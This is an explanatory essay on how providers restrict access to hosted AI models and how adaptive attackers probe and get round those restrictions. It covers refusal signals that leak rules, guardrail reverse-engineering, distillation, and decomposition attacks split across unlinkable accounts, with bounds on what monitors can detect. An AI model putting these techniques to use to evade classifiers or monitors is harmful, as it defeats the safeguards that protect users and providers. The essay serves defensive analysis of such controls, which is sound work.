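# Adaptive attackers and access controls on deployed AI models

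## What access controls restrict and who tries to get past them

An access control on an AI model is any rule the company serving the model sets about who may use it, how much, for what, and what it may return. Companies can set these rules because they run most of the strongest models on their own computers, and users never receive the weights, the billions of numbers set during training that make up the model. A person either opens an account and types into an app, or gets a key and has a program send requests to an API (application programming interface), an address on the provider's servers that accepts and returns text. Each request carries the account's credentials and goes through any checks the provider has installed before it reaches the model. The model's response may go through further checks before the user receives it.

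The provider can attach a condition to any step on that path. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a host can still do after release: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, look for anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model altogether. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these controls over that copy. The new holder can also train the model, at little cost, to stop refusing harmful requests. Toh and Jain cite researchers who did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples), and researchers have removed a closed model's protections this way too, but the provider of a hosted model can detect the attempt and close the account.

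*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the practice of letting people use an AI model while withholding its design. The debate at the time was mostly about which research outputs developers should publish. Shevlane objected that publishing part of a dual-use technology tells users either too little to run it at all or enough to run it for any purpose. Structured access avoids that choice because developers can allow some uses and block others. An early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model that approved users reached through an API. Shevlane distinguished controls on use from controls on modification and reproduction. The second kind protects the first, because a restriction on use does little if users can build a copy without it. The chapter also addresses the complaint that structured access concentrates power in developers, answering that governments or independent bodies could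 set the rules of access.

### The controls, by what they restrict

The crudest test of who may use a model is location. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not serve certain countries, including China. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), companies from those countries kept reaching Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic therefore extended the ban to any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* reports that a clarified version of the rule took effect on 12 November 2026.

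As a second test, Anthropic verifies some users' identities by asking for a government photo ID and a live selfie, which an outside firm, Persona, checks. It is unclear how many users this affects. In June 2026, a spokesperson said it applied to a small subset of accounts that the company had flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* describes wider use, with prompts for access to certain capabilities and during routine integrity checks.

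Vetting goes further, because the provider examines applicants before granting them any access. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required it for model routers and AI gateways, which are services that pass their customers' requests through to its models. Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese article on the new rule, explains that a company that only builds GPT into its own app needs no approval.

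A rate limit caps the number of requests in a given period. Most online services use one to avoid overload. *Threats through use*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, says that rate limits on AI models also serve to slow down an attacker who needs many tries to find something that works. It adds that they do nothing against an attack that needs few tries. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) also allows the company to throttle an account that it suspects of a violation.

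Two mechanisms restrict what a model answers. The first is refusal, in which the model declines a request because its developer trained it to. The second is a classifier, a separate program, often a smaller model, that labels a request or a draft answer as permitted or forbidden and can stop it before the user sees anything. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, for example, announces that the company's cyber safeguards now cover new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography.

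A trained refusal is part of the model, so it still applies when customers use the model through any reseller. Classifiers, logs and human reviewers operate outside the model, and some of them depend on knowing who the customer is. According to Huxiu, this is why OpenAI now requires routers and gateways to maintain safeguards equal to its own.

Some access controls limit what a model returns. Current models usually write out intermediate working before they answer. OpenAI withholds this text, which it calls protected reasoning, because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out and can help others reproduce the model. Providers can also withhold token probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it computes a probability for every candidate token. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues,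 2025) treats seeing these probabilities and seeing only the chosen text as different levels of access for an attacker.

Anthropic's Usage Policy sets out escalating penalties for violations, from a warning through throttling, limits, and suspension to termination. The grounds for a ban on the company's help page include repeated violations, being under 18, and creating an account from an unsupported location. Banned users may appeal. OpenAI's rule for routers and gateways adds coordination between companies, so that a user banned from one such service cannot continue on another.

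### Three aims

Attackers have different goals, and a control that stops one attacker may not matter to another.

Some attackers want help that the provider refuses to everyone, or to everyone without special permission. They may have a valid account. They often need only a few answers, so usage limits barely hinder them, and the provider has to rely mostly on refusals and classifiers.

Others want the model itself, or something close to it. They collect its outputs in bulk and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such effort from the summer of 2026, in which the operators extracted protected reasoning by manipulating conversations with the model, without breaking encryption or getting into a database. Refusals are a weak defence against distillation because ordinary questions can produce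 good training material. Limiting the volume of outputs and keeping the model's reasoning hidden matter much more.

The third aim is to gain access to a model that the provider withholds from the user. The user's requests may be harmless. A firm in an unsupported region might want Claude for routine programming, and a classifier would find nothing wrong with its requests for code. Such users get access through subsidiaries or through relays, which are intermediaries that resell access and hide the end user's identity. Huxiu describes one reseller, b.ai, that has more than two million users and lets customers sign up with a blockchain login and pay anonymously. A business that operates this way seems unlikely to be able to investigate violations, as OpenAI now requires.

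| Control | Forbidden help | Copying the model | Reaching a withheld model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region, identity, vetting | Indirect: the user has a name to lose | Shuts out known rivals | The main barrier |
| Rate limits | Slow down trial and error | Raise the time or the number of accounts needed | Little effect |
| Refusals, classifiers | The main barrier | Weak, since many useful questions are ordinary | None |
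| Hidden reasoning, no token probabilities | Some: fewer clues about near misses | Remove valuable training material | None |
| Suspensions, bans | Depend on recognising the user who returns | Same | Same |

One party can have several aims. In 2025, Anthropic said it was worried that foreign-controlled subsidiaries would first gain access to its models and then distil them. The order matters for defence because, if the identity check fails, the other controls have to deal with a customer who looks legitimate.

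### Fixed plans and adaptive attackers

Suppose a school offers a homework assistant that runs on a hosted model, but doesn't allow it to write graded essays. A student wants it to write one anyway.

A student with a fixed plan copies five requests from a forum, one for an outline and four for paragraphs, and sends them in order whatever happens. The service blocks the third request, so the student's essay is missing a paragraph.

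Another student asks for the whole essay, and the service refuses. The student asks for an outline instead and gets it, then asks for the opening paragraph, mentioning the assignment, and is refused. The same request succeeds when it doesn't mention the assignment. The student guesses that the mention caused the refusal, leaves it out from then on, and gets the remaining paragraphs one at a time. The second student is an adaptive attacker, someone who chooses each new attempt based on how the service responded to earlier ones. The student has also used decomposition, which means splitting a forbidden task into requests that are each permissible and combining the answers elsewhere.

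Security researchers often use "adaptive" in a slightly wider sense. Nasr and colleagues define an adaptive attacker as one who modifies the strategy to counter a particular defence's design and spends considerable resources doing so. That attacker may know the design from the start, whereas the student has to infer it from refusals. In either case, adaptive attacks succeed far more often than fixed ones. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of feedback. An attacker with a fixed profile completed 47.2% of tasks, while one that learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked each request completed 99.4%.

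An attacker can learn this way with an ordinary account. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, describes legitimate API use as a way to gather information and rehearse attacks. Many products run on the same few hosted models, so a weakness that an attacker finds through the API may affect all of them.

The homework example also shows the difference between stateless and stateful monitors. A stateless monitor judges each request alone, so it has no grounds to block a request for an outline or a later one for a paragraph. A stateful monitor also uses earlier requests, so it can detect that one account has already collected an outline and three paragraphs of the same essay, and block the request for a fourth. Most language model services rely on stateless defences, according to Sun and colleagues. Judging single requests better will not catch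 a decomposition in which the service ought to allow every step. A stateful monitor can catch it if the service can tell which requests belong together, which is harder when a student borrows a friend's account for the last two paragraphs.

### Two kinds of error

An access control can fail by letting an attacker through or by turning a legitimate user away. The attack success rate measures the share of attacks that reach their goal, and the false block rate measures the share of legitimate requests that the control refuses. Neither rate is very informative when a provider reports it alone, because the provider can bring either one to zero by neglecting the other. For example, a service that refuses every request stops every attack but also blocks every legitimate user.

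An attack success rate also needs a unit, such as per attempt or per task. If a control stops nine attempts in ten, the attacker succeeds in 10% of attempts. But if the attacker can try the same task ten times, and each try has an independent chance, the success rate per task is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With twenty tries it is 88%. When an attacker splits a task into pieces, the success rate for the whole task is lower than for each piece, because the attacker needs all of them. With four pieces, each with a 90% chance of passing and no second try, the attacker succeeds only 66% of the time. The per-attempt figure in the first case and the single-try figure in the second both understate the success rate of an attacker who can retry.

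False blocks need a similar distinction, between users who happen to want the same thing as the attacker and everyone else. In the homework example, a pupil who asks for a sample outline to learn how outlines work makes a matched benign request: it seeks the same piece of help that the attacker needs. A pupil who asks about photosynthesis belongs to the background. Sun and colleagues measure the two groups separately and combine them as

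overall false block rate = *p* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *B*

where *p* is the share of legitimate requests that are matched, *M* the false block rate among those, and *B* the rate among the rest. They accept a defence only if *M* is at most 1% and *B* at most 0.5%. The reason for two caps is easy to see with made-up numbers. If 2% of legitimate requests are matched, a control that blocks half of them and 0.5% of the rest has an overall rate of about 1.5%. That looks tolerable, though it has made the service close to useless for the people whose work resembles the attack.

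Because attacks are rare, even a control with a low false block rate can block more legitimate requests than attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack and the false block rate is 0.5%, a million requests contain 100 attacks and produce about 5,000 false blocks. If the control stops all 100 attacks, it still refuses about 50 legitimate requests for each attack it stops.

Identity controls also produce false blocks, which take away a user's whole account rather than a single answer. In October 2026, Claude users complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic has not confirmed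 that nationality was the cause, and its published grounds for a ban concern where somebody created the account, not which passport they hold. If the passport alone triggered the bans, these were false blocks by the company's own rules. But some of the accounts may have broken another rule, and the complaints don't show how many Russian passport holders passed the check.

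## What a service reveals through its answers, refusals and bans

The student with the homework assistant guessed an unannounced rule from only two replies. Observable evidence is everything an attacker can see about how a control works, including answers, refusals, errors, delays, bans and published rules. The attacker has to send requests to get some of this evidence, but can get the rest from the provider's documentation and other people's reports.

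### What the attacker can see

The most direct way to learn what a model refuses is to ask it. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) asked models to state their safety policy for each category of harm. A second model sorted the replies into absolute rules, rules with exceptions, and rules that depend on how the user phrases the request, though some replies were too vague to sort. If a model accurately reports that a rule depends on phrasing, that suggests rewording is worth trying. But a model may describe its own behaviour wrongly, and it normally has no information about the classifiers that run outside it.

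The form of a refusal can show an attacker which control produced it, and so which one to work on next. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms on the Claude API. A response stopped by a classifier has a field giving "refusal" as the reason it ended. A request that fails input validation gets an error code, and a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text.

Classifier refusals also carry a label. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the label is either empty or names one of five policy areas: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and everything else. If the developer has switched on automatic fallback, a second Claude model usually answers the refused request, and the response names both models and marks where the second took over. Anthropic has good reason to reveal this much,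 because ordinary work triggers these classifiers too. For example, a developer whose program asks Claude to write its reasoning into a data field needs to know that the field caused the refusal.

Some services return ratings as well as a verdict. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes responses that include a rating of safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and whether the filter acted. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes similar ratings for Gemini, covering both the probability and the severity of harm. Ratings help an adaptive attacker because they can change while the verdict stays the same. If the filter blocks text rated medium or high and the rating falls from high to medium, the attacker is still blocked but knows that the last change helped.

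Error codes give coarser information. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists codes that distinguish, for example, a filter customers can adjust from one they can't. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a separate code for cyber blocks. For customers whose data OpenAI doesn't retain, this error can arrive mid-response, so the text before it gives a rough idea of what triggered the block.

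Token probabilities reveal more about the model than about the rules around it. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) showed that they expose the model's hidden dimension size and let a user check which model an API is serving. If a provider quietly sends users it suspects to a weaker model, those users might detect the switch this way.

Visible reasoning can expose a service's rules, since a model may write down which policy it is applying and why the request falls under it. Anthropic warned that attackers might use Claude's visible thought process to plan better jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since stopped returning the reasoning in plain text, and lists exposed refusal mechanisms and distillation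 among the risks of showing it.

Response time is a noisier clue, partly because checks vary in speed. In the tests in *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025), a small classifier took 0.038 seconds, while large models that reasoned before judging took up to 8.6 seconds. Newer designs narrow the gap. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a time of 0.057 seconds, compared with 0.792 seconds for an older reasoning-based check. The survey *SoK* (2025) points out that a check on the finished answer also has to wait for that answer. A slow refusal may therefore indicate a check on the output, though network traffic and the length of the request also affect response time.

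OpenAI may delay its response to a user it suspects while it runs further checks, and it deliberately makes this delay visible. It then either starts the response or stops the request. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice of such a check doesn't mean the company has found a violation. An attacker can still tell a request that passes after an extra check from one that passes at once.

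An attacker usually learns little about any single request from a ban, because the provider imposes it after many requests. In *unexpected OpenAI API Resource Block*, Alvarez (2025) describes a notice from Microsoft's Azure service that the customer's access was temporarily blocked for behaviour that might violate the content policy. The notice didn't identify the behaviour, and Alvarez could only guess that medical students had uploaded study material with explicit terminology. OpenAI reveals more because it warns customers first. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, then loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. An attacker can learn from the warning that monitoring has detected something, while there is still time to change behaviour.

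An attacker can learn some of what a service blocks for free by reading its published policies. For instance, Anthropic has announced it expects Claude Fable 5 to block "high-risk dual use" cyber work, such as developing exploits, until the company can better limit access to known good actors. An attacker who reads this knows which area the classifier covers, but not which requests in that area it blocks.

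Users also tell each other about the refusals they receive. In the forum thread *Why do models block normal requests as out-of-policy content?*, a user writing an article that mentioned VPNs reported that an OpenAI image model returned a policy error while a text model politely declined. Another user offered an explanation of how the text model checks requests against undisclosed rules. These users were trying to do legitimate work, but attackers can pool their results in the same way.

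Systematic probing can help an attacker identify or imitate a service's guardrails, the classifiers or filters placed around a model. The method in *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) identifies which of four known guardrails an assistant is using. It doesn't handle fully proprietary guardrails, which are harder to identify. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), Yao, Xia and colleagues built imitations of the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 from the guardrails' decisions alone. The imitations matched more than 92% of the rules, for under $85 in API fees. An attacker can test ideas against a good imitation without sending anything to the provider, though building one isn't itself a successful attack.

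### Counting in bits

Bits measure how much an attacker learns from a service's answers, refusals and bans. One bit cuts a set of equally likely possibilities in half. An attacker who has to find one possibility among 1,024 starts with 10 bits of uncertainty, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which one response reduces the attacker's uncertainty. Let *T* be the hidden fact that the attacker wants to know, such as the rule a classifier applies, and *Z* the response. Then

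*I*(*T*; *Z*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *Z*)

where *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty before the response and *H*(*T* | *Z*) the average uncertainty left after it. For possibilities with probabilities *p*ᵢ, the uncertainty is *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

The same quantity also equals *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *T*), so a response can never carry more information than its own unpredictability, *H*(*Z*). An attacker may therefore learn very little from a detailed refusal. Somebody who asks for malware already expects the label "cyber", but a biologist who didn't know why a question about fermentation had failed would learn much more from it.

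Now suppose the attacker collects *N* responses. The total information is the sum of what each response adds to the ones before it:

*I*(*T*; *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₙ) = *I*(*T*; *Z*₁) + *I*(*T*; *Z*₂ | *Z*₁) + … ≤ *N* × *C*

where *n* = *N* and *C* is the most that any one response can add. To be certain of *T*, the attacker needs *H*(*T*) bits, so *N* must be at least *H*(*T*)/*C*. Adapting doesn't get around this limit, because an adaptive attacker chooses each request using only the earlier responses, which the sum already counts. Nor does spreading the requests over several accounts, since *N* counts responses and ignores who received them.

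### One configuration among 1,024

Suppose a request involves ten choices with two options each, for example whether to mention the assignment. That makes 1,024 configurations. Exactly one passes, and all are equally likely at the start. The attacker sends test requests that each involve only some of the choices, and the service allows 10% of them. The unpredictability of such a yes/no reply is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

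Since 10/0.47 is a little over 21, the attacker needs at least 22 replies to be sure of the right configuration. Other kinds of reply give other limits:

| Reply | Most it can carry | Fewest replies for 10 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, "yes" 1% of the time | 0.08 bits | 124 |
| Yes/no, "yes" 10% of the time | 0.47 bits | 22 |
| Yes/no, "yes" half the time | 1 bit | 10 |
| One of four severity ratings, equally common | 2 bits | 5 |

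These numbers are minimums, reached only if every reply is free of noise, no reply repeats what an earlier one implied, and the attacker can always find a test request that splits the remaining possibilities in the required proportion. If the attacker can test only complete configurations, each refusal rules out just one, and the search takes about 512 attempts on average.

A real questioner wastes some questions even when the replies are perfect. In *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) had seven language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play a form of Twenty Questions to identify one item in a table. The models made steady progress but asked more questions than the best possible strategy would have needed.

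An attacker needs far fewer than 22 replies if any passing configuration will do, which is true for many attackers. If 102 of the 1,024 pass, an attacker who tries them at random succeeds about once in ten attempts and has a 90% chance of at least one success within 22, without learning anything about the rule. The information needed falls from 10 bits to log₂(1,024/102), or about 3.3. This case is probably more realistic, because natural language offers many ways to ask for the same thing. A provider that assumes attackers must reconstruct its classifier exactly will overestimate how long the classifier will resist attack.

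### Measurements by type of output

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, applied this kind of reasoning to language models. Their main theorem states that an attacker who accepts a probability of failure ε needs at least

*N* ≥ log₂(1/ε) / *I*ₘₐₓ

queries, where *I*ₘₐₓ is the most information one reply can carry. As a general lower bound this is wrong. Take an attacker who wants to know one yes/no fact, and a reply that states it without error. The reply carries 1 bit and settles the matter after one query, but for ε = 0.001 the formula demands ten.

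A later equation by Kaneko and Baldwin, which rests on a standard result called Fano's inequality, is sound. For *K* equally likely possibilities it gives

*N* ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*

where *I* is the information per reply. With 1,024 possibilities, 0.47 bits per reply and a 1% chance of error, the result is 19 queries, close to the 22 above. With only two possibilities the right-hand side is negative and the formula sets no limit at all. Kaneko and Baldwin treat a jailbreak as exactly such a two-way outcome, success or failure, so for jailbreaks their evidence is the experiments.

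Researchers attacked seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several OLMo 2 and Llama 4 models. They tried to extract a hidden system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), jailbreak the model, and recover text that the model had been made to forget. When they could see only the answer text, they needed about a thousand queries to succeed. Seeing token probabilities as well cut this to about a hundred, and seeing the full reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

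For the two adaptive attack methods, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated information each reply leaked. This relation largely disappeared for a method that only paraphrased its request without using the replies, which fits the idea that leaked information helps only an attacker who uses it. Making the models' output less random reduced the leak and raised the number of queries needed.

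I would be careful with the exact figures, though the ordering is plausible.

The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. For most of them, the "reasoning" was text they wrote when asked to think step by step, unlike the protected reasoning of current services. Kaneko and Baldwin also estimated how much a reply reveals about whether an attempt succeeded, which is different from how much it reveals about the hidden control.

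### Refusals that explain nothing

If detailed refusals help attackers, a provider could make every refusal identical. Dutta and colleagues analyse this option in an appendix by applying their account of question asking to an attacker. The attacker sees refusals, text, error messages, records of tool use, and rough timing and length, and updates its beliefs about the unknown features of the defence after each exchange. It picks its next request by adding the chance of immediate success to a weighted measure of the information it expects to gain. A request that will almost certainly fail can therefore be worth sending if the failure would reveal enough about the defence.

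The defender in this account chooses a design that minimises a weighted sum of the chance of a harmful outcome, the information that the worst-case attacker gains, and the cost of the design, while keeping the service useful enough for legitimate users. Dutta and colleagues also propose measuring how much information leaks per thousand tokens the attacker uses. If a provider could cap that rate, limiting the attacker's tokens would also limit the total amount the attacker could learn. They tested no attacks or defences, and they acknowledge that the information terms are hard to estimate in a real system.

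Their result on uniform refusals is simple. If the service draws every refusal from one fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the hidden features, and nothing else leaks, then the content of a refusal reveals nothing further to an attacker who already knows that the service refused. The last condition matters. Write *Y* for the whole reply and *F* for whether it is a refusal. Then

*I*(*T*; *Y*) = *I*(*T*; *F*) + *I*(*T*; *Y* | *F*)

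Uniform refusals remove the refusals' share of the second term. They leave the first term untouched.

The first term can be large. The homework student's two requests differed only in whether they mentioned the assignment, so even a refusal with no explanation would have revealed the cause. The verdict must carry some information about the rule, because a rule that had no influence on the verdict wouldn't control anything. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the more successful attacker had only these bare verdicts to learn from.

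Uniform refusals can still slow an attacker down. In the example with 1,024 configurations, suppose each refusal also gave one of four equally likely reasons. A reply could then carry up to 0.47 + 0.9 × 2, or about 2.3 bits, and the attacker would need at least 5 replies. Without the reasons, the minimum rises to 22. The increase may matter if each failure takes a lot of time or money or brings a ban closer, but it may hardly matter if attempts take little of either.

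Uniform, unexplained refusals have two drawbacks. Legitimate users also lose the explanation and, like Alvarez, can't fix a problem that nobody will identify. Refusals must also take the same time to be uniform, which may mean slowing down other responses. *Mirage* (2026) gives an idea of the possible delay, though its defence addresses a different timing leak, in which a fast reply shows that the server has recently processed the same text. The strictest setting increases the time for every such reply from about 44 milliseconds to 476. Delaying only refusals would leave most users unaffected, but people who were wrongly refused would wait longer for a refusal with no explanation.

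## Accounts, people and the limits of grouping requests

Hiding the reasons for refusals does nothing against an attacker whose requests the service has no reason to refuse. Decomposition produces exactly such requests.

Suppose a town's tourist office runs a treasure hunt with a cash prize. It also runs an assistant on a hosted model, and the assistant refuses to solve the hunt. The prize is in a box whose lock opens with three numbers: the year the bridge opened, the number of steps in the church tower, and the number of the tram to the harbour. The assistant refuses if a player asks for the code, but a player who asks for each number separately gets all three and opens the box.

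As with the homework requests, a stateless monitor has no grounds to block any one of these questions. Tourists ask them too, so refusing the player would mean refusing the tourists.

### Earlier statements of the problem

Glukhov and others described decomposition in *LLM Censorship* (2023) under the name Mosaic Prompts. They concluded that filtering a model's outputs can't guarantee safety unless the filter severely limits the model's usefulness. They recommended treating this as a computer security problem and using access controls and user monitoring to reduce the risk.

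Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, changed what researchers measure. The usual test of a jailbreak is whether the model produced a forbidden text. Their test is how much more the attacker knows afterwards. If the attacker gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of *p* before the exchange and *p*′ after it, the leak is

*p*′ × log(*p*′ / *p*)

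Small open models put questions to a larger model and then answered multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. Decomposition attacks leaked more information than PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, in all four comparisons, and three of the differences were statistically significant. They also set off the filter less often. With Mistral 7B as the attacker and biology as the subject, the filter flagged an average of 0.34 exchanges per decomposition attack and 1.15 per PAIR attack.

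The same paper proves that limiting the leak makes the service less useful to legitimate users. In its example of a defence, the service randomly replaces answers with an empty reply, often enough that no single request leaks more than a set amount on average. If the answers are independent given what the attacker already believes, the leaks add up. Say the most revealing answer would leak *L*, and the provider wants ten answers together to leak no more than *L*. Each may then leak *L*/10 on average, so the service has to withhold nine answers in ten from everyone the rule covers. The provider also needs to know how many answers one attacker will collect, and it can't count them if the attacker uses accounts that the provider can't link.

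Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that an attacker can split a harmful task between two models. Many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. The attacker can give the hard part to a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the easy part to a weak model that accepts them. In one test, the task was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded, and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded in 2% of cases, or 3% when it split the task and did both parts itself. Together they succeeded in 43%, without the strong model producing anything its developer would have wanted it to refuse. These are old models, and GPT-4 judged the results, but judging errors can't easily explain so large a gap.

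### Two worlds with the same log

The tourist office might try a stateful monitor, which would detect that one account had asked for all three numbers. Whether that works depends on how accounts correspond to people. A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can identify as belonging together, for instance because they share an account. A coalition is the party that collects and combines the answers, however many accounts it uses. One coalition may control many linkable groups. A single linkable group can also contain requests from several unrelated parties, as when family members share an account but use it for separate purposes.

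Monitors can detect an attack well if all of it stays in one linkable group. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on transcripts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. The monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks, meaning they had a 95% chance of rating a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless transcript. Their timing was much worse. The paper counted a warning as useful only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task, and every monitor often missed that window. Warningster the task is complete can't prevent anything, while those before the first harmful step interrupt a user who has not yet done anything wrong.

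Now suppose the three questions come from three accounts.

| Time | Account | Request | World 1: who gets the answer | World 2: who gets the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | A | When did the bridge open? | Anna | Anna |
| 10:15 | B | How many steps does the tower have? | Ben | Anna |
| 10:40 | C | Which tram goes to the harbour? | Chris | Anna |

The service's log contains only the first three columns. In World 1, three tourists each learn one fact. In World 2, Anna controls all three accounts and opens the box. A monitor that decides from the log acts identically in both worlds. If it allows all three requests, Anna wins the prize in World 2. If it blocks the question about the tram, it stops Anna in World 2 but also refuses Chris in World 1, who only wants to go to the harbour. Chris's question in World 1 is a matched benign request.

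Sun and colleagues prove that no amount of computing can overcome this limit. Their result also covers everything a service can derive from the log, including draft answers, classifier scores, and the activity inside the model. Identical logs produce identical derived signals, apart from random variation unrelated to who is behind the accounts, so the service needs information from outside the log to tell the worlds apart.

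### What the argument assumes

The two worlds show that a monitor can't know which requests form an attack. They don't show how much damage this does, since a monitor might still stop most attacks at a small cost to everyone else. To calculate that cost, Sun and colleagues assume the following:

- The forbidden task splits into several pieces, which they call operations. The service refuses the whole task but would allow each piece alone, and the attacker's own model can't do the task unaided.
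- Ordinary users ask for the same pieces.
- The monitor has the text of every request so far, its linkable group and other declared metadata, and a record of its own decisions. It can compute for as long as it likes. It may even have a perfect list of which request supplies which piece. It has to decide before the service releases the answer, and it doesn't know who combines the answers.
- The attacker can send each piece from a fresh identity and combine the answers outside the service.
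- Given everything the monitor can see, the attacker's request for a piece is equally likely to be any of the requests for that piece. This condition is called exchangeability.

In the simplest version of the result, the attacker also fixes the plan in advance and tries each piece only once, and no piece is part of more than one task.

The assumption about the monitor's knowledge favors the defender, because no real monitor has a perfect list of pieces or unlimited computing power. If this ideal monitor can't reduce the attack success rate below some level, a weaker one with the same kind of information can't either.

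### The limit for a single attempt

Under these assumptions, the lowest attack success rate that any monitor can achieve is

max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

The rate is per task, for the task the attacker completes most often. *B* is the expected number of matched benign requests that the monitor blocks during one attack campaign. *D* is the total number of requests, over all tasks, that ordinary users make for the piece of each task that the fewest of them ask for.

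In the treasure hunt, suppose 40 tourists ask about the bridge, 25 about the tower, and 10 about the tram. There is only one task, and its least requested piece is the tram number, so *D* is 10. To stop the player every time, the assistant has to refuse all ten tourists who ask about the tram. If the office is willing to refuse only five on average, the player succeeds half the time. Blocking the bridge question would also stop the player, but it would leave 40 tourists without an answer.

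To prove the bound, suppose the monitor blocks the attacker's request for one piece of a task with probability *p*, and *c* ordinary users also want that piece. By exchangeability, their matched requests are blocked with the same probability on average, so the expected number of false blocks is *c* × *p*. If the least requested piece of the task has *d* matched requests, the expected false blocks over all its pieces total at least *d* times the sum of the pieces' blocking probabilities. To stop the task, the monitor has to block at least one piece, and the probability of that is at most the same sum. Stopping the task with probability *r* therefore causes at least *d* × *r* expected false blocks. Adding up over all tasks gives *B* ≥ *D* × *r*, so the attacker's success rate, 1 − *r*, is at least 1 − *B*/*D*.

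A monitor can reach this limit by picking the least requested piece of each task and making one random choice for the whole campaign. With probability *B*/*D* it blocks every request for those pieces, and otherwise it blocks nothing. The attacker's chance of completing at least one task is then 1 − *B*/*D*, the same as the chance of completing any particular task. Making a separate random choice for each task would give the same success rate per task, but an attacker who tried many tasks would almost certainly complete at least one.

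### What it costs to stop every attack

Sun and colleagues apply the formula to 91 tasks with 365 pieces in total. If each piece has one matched benign request, *D* is 91, one for each task. Stopping every attack means blocking 91 of the 365 matched requests, or 24.9%.

Their real collection has 11,393 matched requests, between 10 and 53 for each piece. The least requested pieces from each of the 91 tasks have 1,998 matched requests in total, so stopping every attack means refusing 17.5% of all matched requests. Under Sun and colleagues' 1% cap, the monitor can refuse only about 114. Then *B*/*D* is 114/1,998, or 5.7%, and the attacker still succeeds at least 94.3% of the time on some task. A monitor can do better on average by concentrating on tasks with a rarely requested piece instead of protecting every task equally. Stopping attacks on the quarter of tasks that require the fewest refusals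 means refusing 2.2% of matched requests.

These figures assume that a linkable group gives no information about whether its owner is an attacker. Suppose instead that the ordinary users who want a piece all belong to one group, which the service recognises when it returns, while the attacker always appears as a new group. The monitor can then choose one piece per task and refuse the first request for it from any new group. This stops the attacker, who tries only once, and blocks only the first request from the ordinary group. Over 91 tasks, that makes 91 false blocks out of 11,393 requests, or 0.8% instead of 17.5%.

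Real services presumably fall in between. Sun and colleagues also distributed the matched requests among groups at random, in 800 different ways, and applied the same rule at a false block rate of 1%. Attack success had a median of 80%, but was 36% or less in the 5% of arrangements most favourable to the provider and at least 91% in the least favourable 5%. A provider's protection depends heavily on the habits of its legitimate users, which it can measure but can't choose. Even in the favourable arrangements, the advantage soon disappears if the attacker retries.

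### How the benchmark was built

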